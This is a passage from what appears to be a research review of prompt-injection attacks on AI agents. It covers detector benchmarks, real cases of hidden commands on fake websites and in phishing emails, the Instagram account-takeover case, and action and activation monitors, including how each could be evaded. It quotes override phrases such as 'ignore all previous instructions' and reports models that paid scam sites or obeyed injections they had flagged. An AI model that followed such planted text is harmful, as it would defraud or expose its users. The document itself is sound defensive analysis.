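| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

Most of the large models now detect nearly every injection, but they also flag between a seventh and a quarter of benign pages. Opus 5.5 raises far fewer false alarms but misses about a fifth of the attacks. Chen and colleagues ran every model with the same detection prompt and its default settings, so some of these differences may reflect how cautiously each model interpreted the prompt rather than how well it can detect an injection.

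The benchmark results do not show that current detectors reliably catch subtle attacks. The benchmark labels 37,095 of its injections as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealth. If the test set has the same mix, a detector that missed every indirect and stealth injection could still catch 95.9% of the total.

The mix also does not show that subtle attacks are rare on real websites, because an injection that none of the selection checks recognised could not enter the benchmark. The candidate pages came from a classifier that looks for injections and from a list of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and the researchers kept only pages with at least four of six votes. This selection also inflates the detection rates, because other models had already recognised every injection in the test.

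One result from Chen and colleagues does bear on wording. They also presented each page in Markdown, a simpler text format, after checking that this version kept the whole injection. The detection rate fell by 4.2 percentage points for attacks that order the agent to ignore earlier instructions, but by 13.7 to 15.9 points for three other types, including attempts to override the user's preferences. Detectors seem to recognise the most familiar commands easily in any format.

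#### Training on pairs

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs. It gives each page a score, and the training reduces the following quantity, in which f(a) is the score of the attacked page and f(c) the score of its clean copy:

½ [BCE(f(a), 1) + BCE(f(c), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(a) + f(c)).

The first part, binary cross-entropy (BCE), penalises the detector for misclassifying either page. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises it unless the attacked page scores higher than the clean copy by roughly a margin m. Softplus is a smooth version of a penalty that is zero above the margin. Since the two pages differ only in the injection, the detector can lower the second penalty only by responding to the injection.

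This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms caused by a page's topic or layout, and BrowseSafe-Guard has by far the best balance in the table. But unlike the other models, it was trained on injections from the same collection as the test. The method also relies on differences between malicious and honest text, so it would learn nothing from a pair in which the same sentence is true on one page and false on the other.

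#### Detected but followed

Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out user tasks on the attacked pages, which allows a rare comparison of detection and attack success. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model at least partly followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection in the separate detection test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%.

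A model can evidently recognise an attack when asked to look for one and still fall for it during another task, which is a reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model. The result also gives an estimate of d, the share of successful attacks that a monitor catches. On average, the same models detected the attack on about 78% of all attacked pages in Markdown, so the injections that worked were only slightly harder to detect than the rest. The comparison is rough because weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B account for many of the successful attacks and few of the detections.

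A second test points to a larger gap. The researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so that the agent saw a notice instead of any page the detector flagged. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. Without it, about 41 of 1,024 attacks succeeded. If it had stopped successful attacks at the same rate as all attacks, about two would still have succeeded, but 14 did. Some of these may have succeeded because the detector blocked the page, since an attacker may only want to disrupt the user's task. The detector also blocked 6.9% of clean pages and lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%.

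An automated attacker that could revise its text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, succeeded in 84.2% of tasks with the detector and 93.6% without it.

### Large files

A detector can also miss an attack because it has too much other text to read. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test of AI models that review code for abuse. The company, which runs other people's scripts on its network, had found a script with thousands of lines of comments assuring any AI reviewer that the code was safe. Its researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and had seven unnamed models judge them in a total of 18,400 calls.

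The models flagged an average of 67.3% of the scripts without added comments, 53.3% when comments made up a tiny share of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter of it. A few reassuring comments can thus mislead a reviewer, but large numbers of them make detection more likely. A modest number of comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but hardly affected one of the more advanced models.

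File size mattered far more. The models caught nearly all the malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, with or without comments. In the large files, a few lines of malicious code sat among thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries.

File size may explain part of the apparent effect of sparse comments. The same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the scripts with a tiny share of comments probably included most of the large ones, which the models tended to miss anyway. The drop from 90% to 67% is more convincing because it compares one model's results with and without comments.

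The test also doesn't fully isolate the effect of script size. The large scripts were different programs from the small ones, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 to fit the models' limits, which may have removed some of the malicious code. Every script was malicious, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how many harmless scripts the models would have flagged.

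Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review, which works because comments do not affect what the code does. An agent that reads web pages or email cannot do this, because it often needs the same text that might mislead it. It could instead split a long page into pieces and check each one, as BrowseSafe does. That should make a short injection easier to find, but false alarms would add up across the pieces, as they do across comments.

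## Attacks observed in real use

Cloudflare ran its test after finding a real script that tried to mislead AI reviewers. Other companies have searched web pages and emails for similar attempts, and they mostly describe explicit commands hidden from human readers. But several of these searches looked specifically for such commands, and they rarely show whether any agent obeyed them.

### Two fake websites

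In July 2026, the cloud security company Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two fraudulent websites. The first posed as documentation for a Python software package. Its operators filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the package would probably find it. They used text outside the visible area and metadata meant for search engines to claim that a missing licence was causing an error and that a $3 key would fix it. The site took payment in cryptocurrency and then displayed a fake key.

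This manipulation is subtle because the payment looks like a routine step in getting software to work. It is only partly hidden, since a developer who opened the page would see the same payment options.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might also pay occasionally.

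The test also lacked an honest site that charged a real fee, so we cannot tell whether the 22 models recognised the fraud or would have refused to pay anyone. The agent's instructions covered browsing, reading documentation and giving guidance, but not buying anything. Judging by StakeBench, an agent with the user's permission to buy licences might have paid more often.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to ignore their earlier instructions, treat the site as the official one and rank it first in searches for DeBank. It also told them not to mention the word "Auction", which was part of the site's address and could have revealed that the site was fake. These commands are overt manipulation, but the site also made false claims, for example by naming the real DeBank as the publisher in its metadata.

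For this site, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses were trustworthy for DeBank.

| Pages the agent received | Models that judged the fake site genuine |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the official one | GPT-5.4 |
| Only the fake site | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler summarises this as 2 of 26 models failing, but no more than one failed in any condition. GPT-5.4 apparently failed with other sources and passed without them, the opposite of what one would expect if extra context helps. With so few failures, this could easily be chance. The question may also have made the test too easy by prompting the agents to think about trust, which a user who simply asks an agent to open DeBank would not do.

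The subtle site misled more models than the overt one, but this is weak evidence that wording made the difference, because one site had to get the agent to spend money and the other had to pass an inspection.

Zscaler describes the results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own sandbox. The first site's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but these were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may come from earlier attacks. Zscaler does not report that any real user's agent paid.

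The people behind the documentation site seem to have tried overt commands as well. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories that led to similar sites. One of these, which posed as a blog about running, also appears in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The blog's hidden text contained a notice of a critical system override and a command for the agent to buy a pair of running shoes immediately.

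### Injections on web pages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took its sample from the company's own detections on the web and identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing an injection. It classified each injection by the attacker's goal, how the page delivered the text, and how the attacker tried to get past a model's safeguards.

The most common goal was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The attack text was most often in plain view (37.8% of cases). The next most common methods were hiding it in the attributes of the page's code (19.8%) and using style settings to stop the browser from displaying it (16.9%).

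Unit 42 classified the wording of 85.2% of cases as social engineering. The category includes overt attacks, such as claims to have switched the model into a developer mode, so the figure can't be read as the share of subtle attacks. All 12 published examples carry the label, including one that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and print the word "cabbage" five million times.

By the definitions used here, at least eight of the 12 examples are overt, and all eight were hidden from people. Both examples in plain view are subtle. A fake betting site's footer recommends the site as the only trusted source, and a copyright notice on a personal website includes a request meant to extract a company's contact details. This pattern makes sense because a hidden command doesn't have to look normal to human visitors. But Unit 42 picked the examples as illustrations and does not report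 how wording and visibility were related in the full sample.

The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, hidden and encoded in different ways. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. It rated the severity of attacks by what the attackers were trying to do, because it had little information on which attacks succeeded.

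Google published a broader search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages, and filtered them in three steps:

1. A text search selected pages with well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or remarks addressed to any AI that reads the page.
2. Gemini judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
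3. People reviewed the results.

Early searches mostly returned articles and research papers about prompt injection. Unit 42's article would probably cause a false alarm, because it begins with a visible notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

Many of the injections Google found were not serious attacks. Some were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone, and some were meant to add useful context to AI summaries. Others were meant to promote a business or keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions in web pages.

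Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were simple. On several sites, attackers tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer, but Google considered the example it published unlikely to succeed. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also does not say whether the figure accounts for differences in snapshot size, which could explain part of the increase.

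### Emails for people and their assistants

On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both human and AI readers (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware.

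The same email contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox and persuade the recipient to open it. Such an attack can work even if the assistant cannot take actions itself, because the recipient takes the harmful action.

Barracuda also described an invoice email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. This resembles the earlier case of the fraudulent bank account, except that the attacker gives an instruction as well as a false fact. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before the assistant reads the email, which would stop this version but not an email that states the false account details in plain view.

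Barracuda analysed one campaign and did not say how widespread it was. Mascellino reports no evidence that an assistant followed the instructions.

Other phishing emails contain hidden text with no instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that the email security company Sublime Security found messages with an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel in tiny type. The senders apparently hoped that so much harmless text would lead an AI filter to classify the email as safe. A Sublime engineer saw a few dozen different cases in one week, but none that worked.

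Hiding harmless text in phishing attacks is an old trick. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million attacks that used it. The hidden text also targets traditional filters, so that figure is not a count of manipulated agents. But it does show that attackers will use text without commands on a large scale when they think it helps.

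### The Instagram accounts

The case with the clearest harm involved an AI support assistant that Meta announced in December 2025 to help people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Attackers asked it to send a verification code for someone else's account to an email address they controlled. They used no hidden text and did not try to override the assistant's instructions. The assistant complied, and the attackers could then reset the password and take over the account.

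According to Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, the breach affected 20,225 people. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the attacks began around 17 April, based on the same listing, and continued until early June. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

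Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts from the attack. Whittaker writes that the attack worked only on accounts without it. Engadget, which published before Meta's notice, cites security researchers who said that the attack worked even on accounts with this protection.

A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. In its later breach notice, Meta said the assistant had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the system, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta disabled the assistant, removed the code that let it reset accounts and told affected users to reset their passwords. It also began checking its other chatbots for similar problems.

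The attackers were the assistant's users, so this is not prompt injection as defined earlier. Their wording was subtle because the request looked like ordinary account recovery, and the deception was about who was asking. As with the supplier's email about a new bank account, an honest person might write the same message. A check on the email address was missing, and it could have stopped the attackers however they phrased the request.

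If Meta's explanation is right, the case is partly an ordinary software failure. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests, but the main mistake was letting a conversation replace an ownership check.

### Route, wording and visibility

The table classifies the main cases on the three scales introduced earlier.

| Case | Route | Wording | Visible to people? | Evidence of success |
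|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation | Third party | Implied | Partly | 4 of 26 models paid in Zscaler's tests |
| Fake DeBank site | Third party | Open, with false claims | Injection hidden, site visible | 2 of 26 models misjudged it in Zscaler's tests |
| Scam advertisement | Third party | Open | Injection hidden, advertisement visible | No confirmed success |
| Betting site's footer | Third party | Implied | Yes | None reported |
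| Phishing email for two readers | Third party | Instruction, exact wording not reported | Injection hidden, email visible | None reported |
| Phishing email with harmless padding | Third party | No instruction in the padding | Padding hidden, email visible | Sublime saw no success |
| Instagram takeovers | User | Implied | Yes, to the attacker | 20,225 people affected |

The table leaves out demonstrations because they can show that an attack is possible but not that criminals use it. In one such demonstration, researchers misled six AI browsers by framing an attack as a game.

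The last column doesn't support a ranking of overt and subtle attacks either. The Instagram attackers could talk to the assistant directly, and they exploited a system that lacked a basic check. Website operators can't talk to a visiting agent directly, and they face a similarly weak system only if that agent happens to be poorly protected.

### What the searches miss

Google first selects pages by known phrases, and acknowledges that this step may miss less common ones. Gemini and human reviewers then check only the selected pages, so they can remove false alarms but cannot recover pages that the first step missed. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also relied on phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions or that address it as a language model.

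Such a search finds mostly overt attacks even if subtle ones are common. The size of the distortion depends on how often the search recognises each kind. Suppose a scan with the detection rates of the combined detector in *WAInjectBench* (about 48% with explicit instructions and 4% without) found 960 attacks with instructions and 20 without. The estimated true numbers would be

- with instructions: 960 / 0.48 = 2,000
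- without instructions: 20 / 0.04 = 500

Attacks without instructions would make up 2% of the findings but 20% of all attacks. A search based on command phrases probably detects almost no attacks without instructions. Its count then can't be corrected, because finding none is compatible with almost any true number.

Searching for hidden text as well would catch the romance novel in a phishing email, but not the betting site's footer or a false recall claim in the middle of a shop page. Neither method finds visible text that contains no commands. Google's archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, as well as all private email.

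It's also unclear what such a search should count. People wrote fake reviews and invented recalls long before AI agents existed, and the same text can mislead both a shopper and an agent. Researchers looking for attacks on agents would have to guess whom each author meant to mislead. They could instead count how often agents acted on false text, but that would require data on what agents did as well as on what websites contain.

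The Instagram case came to light when researchers on X pointed to screenshots and videos of account takeovers. Unlike with the web injections, no one had to recognise a suspicious phrase first.

### Data that would correct the bias

One way to find subtle attacks is to work backwards from harm. A company that runs shopping agents could examine what the agent had read before it acted in every case that led to a disputed payment, returned order or complaint. This would find a false claim that a product had been recalled as readily as an overt command, provided the company had kept the user's request, the pages the agent read and the actions it took.

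Complaints are also biased, because users who don't notice the manipulation don't complain about it. Someone who receives a decent but overpriced printer may be satisfied. Companies would therefore also need to review a random sample of ordinary sessions, including those that seemed to go well. Reviewers would have to check facts, for instance by asking the rival whether it had really recalled its printers, because searching the page only for commands would again miss manipulation that contains none.

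Random samples would have to be large. If reviewers find no manipulation in n independent sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

3 / n.

Even if reviewers found no manipulation in 3,000 sessions, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases a day for a service with a million daily sessions. Reviewing a larger share of sessions that involve payments or account changes would make better use of reviewers' time, as long as the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

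The data should also record how many agents encountered each attack, how many acted on it, and whether a monitor flagged it before they acted. Zscaler's 4 of 26 is a share of models and doesn't measure the share of visits that ended in a payment. With these counts for both overt and subtle attacks, researchers could estimate how often each type succeeds undetected in real use.

Incident records also need to distinguish between attempts, successful tests and actual losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary saying that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses. Zscaler's own report documents payments by agents only in its sandbox, where no real money was at risk.

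## Monitors that watch the agent's actions and internal state

Content detectors and searches of live websites for attacks rely largely on suspicious wording. A monitor can instead watch the agent rather than the attacker's text. Task Shield and AlignmentCheck check whether each step serves the user's request. MELON tests whether the agent would do the same thing without that request, and TaskTracker examines the model's internal state for signs that its task has changed.

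These monitors all check whether the agent has departed from what the user wanted, so they should catch a disguised instruction about as readily as an open one if it leads the agent away from the request. They may miss a false claim, which can mislead the agent while it still does what the user asked.

### Checking actions against the user's request

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise how to make one dish on a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction to answer such questions with recipes and costs for every dish. The instruction looks harmless, but an agent that follows it reveals more than the user asked for and increases the user's costs. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The Task Shield* to argue that a monitor should check whether an instruction serves the user's task, rather than whether it looks harmful.

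Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message, including implied ones. The user's instructions become a list of tasks. The model then takes each instruction from another source, and each step the agent plans, and scores from 0 to 1 how much it contributes to each task. If c(e, t) is the score of instruction e for task t, Task Shield treats e as misaligned when

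c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₖ) = 0.

It blocks misaligned tool calls, warns the agent about the instruction and reminds it of the user's tasks. The agent can then try again.

The rule is lenient because an instruction passes if it contributes even slightly to a single task. Even the menu footer might pass, since the recipes requested in it include the one the user wanted.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking work, with GPT-4o as both agent and monitor. The strongest attack presented the attacker's goal as an important instruction. Task Shield cut its success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%, and from 27.2% to 2.2% on GPT-4o mini. Task Shield did worst on the banking tasks, where 6.3% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, perhaps because a fraudulent transfer resembles the user's own payments more than, for example, a strange chat message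 resembles the user's other work.

The results include the share of ordinary tasks completed but not a false-positive rate. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 69.1% of the 97 tasks on its own and 73.2% with Task Shield. This suggests that false alarms did little harm, but Task Shield's reminders may have helped the agent enough to hide some false alarms. Simply repeating the user's request raised completion to 84.5%.

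Task Shield needs extra model calls for extraction and scoring at every message. Jia and colleagues say they tested only one benchmark and one family of models because of the cost of these calls.

#### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck, the action monitor that let through most of the forged-data attacks, is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards from Meta. Each time the agent chooses an action, a second language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the new action and the agent's reasoning for it, then checks whether the action serves a goal other than the user's. LlamaFirewall keeps the raw output of the agent's tools away from this model so that an attacker's text cannot easily manipulate the monitor too (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

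AlignmentCheck, using Llama 4 Maverick, detected over 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5% on Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them malicious. Smaller models raised more false alarms.

A second test comes close to measuring d, the share of successful attacks that a monitor stops. Chennabasappa and colleagues took recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models and counted a successful attack as stopped if the monitor flagged that run. The third column is calculated from their success rates.

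| Monitor | Attack success rate | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 57% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 84% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 90% | 42.7% |

These values of d may be too high, because a flag anywhere in the run counted, even if it came after the harmful action. The two monitors also missed some of the same attacks. If their misses had been independent, only about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded against both.

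AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about a tenth of the ordinary runs that would otherwise have succeeded, roughly four times its false-positive rate on Meta's own scenarios. It also calls a large model after every action, and in one published example, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions.

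All the attacks in this test used the same conspicuous template, which helps explain why Prompt Guard 2 did so much better here than on forged data. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks, and they expect AlignmentCheck to catch the subtler ones.

But AlignmentCheck's instructions limit how many attacks it can catch. They tell the model to accept an action related to the user's request even if it isn't directly aligned with it, and to accept it when in doubt. This is a reasonable way to limit false alarms, but it makes the monitor most lenient towards attacks close to the user's task, which were the most likely to succeed in StakeBench.

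Subtle wording might also affect AlignmentCheck through the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that agents often explain their motives, for example by writing that they are transferring money because a website told them to. That explanation is easy to recognise as a sign of manipulation. An agent deceived by fake ordering terms might instead write that it is following the supplier's normal procedure, which sounds legitimate.

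### Running the agent again without the request

MELON, from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, uses a kind of experiment to find out what caused an action. If an agent would send the same email whether or not the user had asked for anything, the idea probably came from something it read. MELON works in four steps:

1. The agent reads some content and chooses its next tool call, but does not carry it out yet.
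2. The same model runs again on everything the tools have returned so far, with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The task is to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON saves the tool calls from this masked run and compares the agent's planned call with all those saved so far.
4. If the planned call is similar enough to a saved one, MELON stops the agent.

MELON saves the masked run's calls because the agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while the masked run can start the attacker's task immediately. To compare two calls, MELON describes each in words, turns the descriptions into embeddings and checks whether their similarity exceeds 0.8. It ignores some details, so two emails to the same stranger match even if their text differs.

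The reasoning behind the method is that a successful attack makes the agent's action almost independent of the request:

P(action | request, content) ≈ P(action | content).

In normal work, the action is much more likely with the request than without it.

Zhu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on AgentDojo, with 629 cases for each.

| Model | Average attack success without MELON | With MELON | Ordinary tasks completed without MELON | With MELON |
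|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

When Zhu and colleagues also repeated the user's request to the agent, GPT-4o completed 76.3% of tasks, recovering most of those it had lost, and attack success stayed at 0.3%.

On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms in nine of the 97 ordinary tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reveal a real security risk. That may be true, but the agent still doesn't finish the user's task. A buyer who tells an agent to follow a shop's ordering steps could have the same problem.

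The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it adds less delay because it can happen at the same time as the first.

#### Attacks that MELON missed

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them (73%), the attacker's goal required no tool call, only a particular answer to the user, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect these attacks. In most of the others, the tool calls differed between the two runs, for example because the agent already had information that it looked up again in the masked run.

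This gap matters for subtle manipulation. The product descriptions in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* worked by getting the agent to recommend a product to a user, who then made the choice. MELON would have had no tool call to compare when the agent gave its advice.

In a test with GPT-4o, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the monitor compared both the answers and the tool calls from two runs, versus 1.0% when it compared only the tool calls. Including the answers let more attacks through because they differed between runs even when the harmful actions matched.

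#### How far the proof goes

Zhu and colleagues also offer a guarantee for a version of MELON that repeats the masked run with n different neutral tasks and averages the similarities. Let μ be the expected similarity when an attack has hijacked the agent, and θ the threshold for an alarm. If μ is greater than θ, the probability of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.00018, which does not match their formula.)

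The bound assumes that the masked runs make independent errors, but they all use the same model on the same content, so a text that fails to trigger one may well fail to trigger the rest. A hundred extra runs per step would also take a lot of compute. More importantly, the guarantee applies only if μ exceeds θ, meaning that the masked runs tend to reproduce the harmful action. There is little reason to expect that if the content has nothing that reads as an instruction.

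### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. A probe could in principle detect that a model has picked up a new task before the model has written or done anything.

An early example is TaskTracker, from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*. It records the model's activations after the user's request, records them again after the model has also read the outside content, and subtracts one from the other:

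Δ = a(request + content) − a(request).

A simple linear classifier then decides whether Δ looks like the effect of ordinary information or of an added instruction.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on questions about short passages of text, some of which contained an extra, harmless task. They then tested the probes on passages with malicious instructions and other tasks that were not in the training data. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.99 in the best layers.

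In one of three further tests on wording, the injected text asked the model to answer a question about the passage, while the benign text contained the same question as a natural part of the prose. On Phi-3 3.8B, the probe distinguished the two almost perfectly in the later layers (AUROC 0.99) but not in the first layers (about 0.6). This means the probe was not just detecting a change of topic or the presence of a question.

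In another test, Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the sentences that announced the injected task and left only a polite request to answer it. They used a version of TaskTracker that measures how far the content moves the model from its original task.

| Model | Clean text | Polite request only | Request with an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
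| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

The signal weakened, by about half on Llama 3 8B, but remained well above the level for clean text. The probe may have recognised milder requests less well, or the models may have been less likely to treat them as instructions. Even the polite request openly asked for something, so the result is little evidence about instructions disguised as shop terms.

The hardest test used about 13,000 private examples, including very subtle injections. TaskTracker's AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.728 for an early version of Prompt Guard. Retraining TaskTracker on similar data raised its AUROC to 0.989. But the set also included long documents, several languages and code, so it is unclear from a single score how much of the drop came from subtle wording.

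An AUROC also doesn't give the false-positive rate, which depends on where a developer sets the alarm threshold. Text containing instructions for someone else is an obvious source of false alarms. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise ordinary chatbot conversations, the average distance was 1.15, much closer to the distance for injected examples than to that for clean text. Strongly telling the model to ignore instructions in the conversation reduced the distance to 0.54.

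The distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. TaskTracker therefore detects that a model has registered an instruction but can't tell whether the model will follow it, so it would interrupt the agent over many attacks that would have failed anyway.

The method takes little compute because it generates no text. It needs one short extra pass through the model to process the request, and the classifier adds almost no compute. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add such a probe itself.

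#### Probes in Gemini

Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Google did not train them to detect third-party text that hijacks an agent, so their error rates don't measure how well they detect prompt injection. OpenAI likewise added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

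The Gemini work is still useful here because a probe for injections would face some of the same practical problems, including long inputs. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 suspicious tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, averaging shrinks their contribution by a factor of 9,000. Such a probe missed 99.1% of harmful requests placed in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0%. A similar change might help a monitor find one instruction on a long web page.

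Its other error rates depended heavily on the kind of input.

| Input | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% |
| Very long coding requests | False alarm | 1.2% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | Miss | 26.3% |
| Harmful requests that another model had disguised | Miss | 42.5% |

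The activation probe missed gradual requests about three times as often as direct ones and disguised requests about five times as often. The test sets differ in more than subtlety, so these ratios are only a rough guide to its effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same inputs, also did worse on the subtler requests, but it missed only 13.5% of the gradual ones and 20.7% of the disguised ones.

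The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by combining the two, using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8%, though the margins of error were wide. An agent that reads hundreds of pages a day would benefit from a similar arrangement, provided the probe doesn't misclassify subtle attacks with high confidence.

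### The printer case

Task Shield, AlignmentCheck and MELON were tested mostly on overt commands, which newer models often resist without help, as GPT-5.2 did in the forged-data experiment. We have to infer how the monitors would handle subtler text mainly from their design.

The table does this for an agent that has to compare printer suppliers and order from the best one. Its entries are predictions, not measurements, for the case where each text succeeds in manipulating the agent.

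| Text on the seller's page | Checks against the request | MELON | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to send the seller the user's contacts | Flag the action | Flags it | Flags it |
| Open command to buy this shop's printer | Probably accept the order | Flags it | Flags it |
| Ordering terms that present registering the shop as preferred supplier as routine | May flag the registration | May flag it | May flag it |
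| False claim that a rival has recalled its printers | Accept the order | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The designs differ in how they would handle the open command to buy. An order from this shop looks like what the user asked for, so AlignmentCheck would have little reason to flag it. Task Shield also examines the instructions on the page and might flag the command to disregard the user. MELON doesn't need to judge whether the order is appropriate, because its masked run would read the command and place the same order, which would reveal the attack.

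All three designs have some chance of catching the disguised instruction about registration. The user asked for one purchase, so a monitor that compares the registration with that request can detect the added lasting preference for a supplier, however politely the terms are written. But a lenient monitor may treat registration as a normal part of buying. MELON would catch the instruction if the model also treated the terms as an instruction in the masked run, but with no purchase under way there, the model might just summarise them. A probe would respond if the model represented the registration as a new task, even without any suspicious words, but the signal could be weak if the model represented it as one more detail of the order.

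The false recall claim is different because the agent never leaves the user's task. It drops the rival, as a careful buyer would if the recall were real, and orders from the best remaining supplier. The order serves the request, so it gives AlignmentCheck and Task Shield no grounds to stop it. The masked run contains no instruction to follow and buys nothing, so MELON finds no match. The model has new information but the same task, so there is no change of task for a probe trained on such changes to detect.

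MELON could in theory mask the seller's page instead of the request. The agent would then buy from the rival, which would prove that the page had changed its choice. But honest pages also change an agent's choice, as they should when it compares suppliers, so this test would not prove that the page had manipulated the agent.

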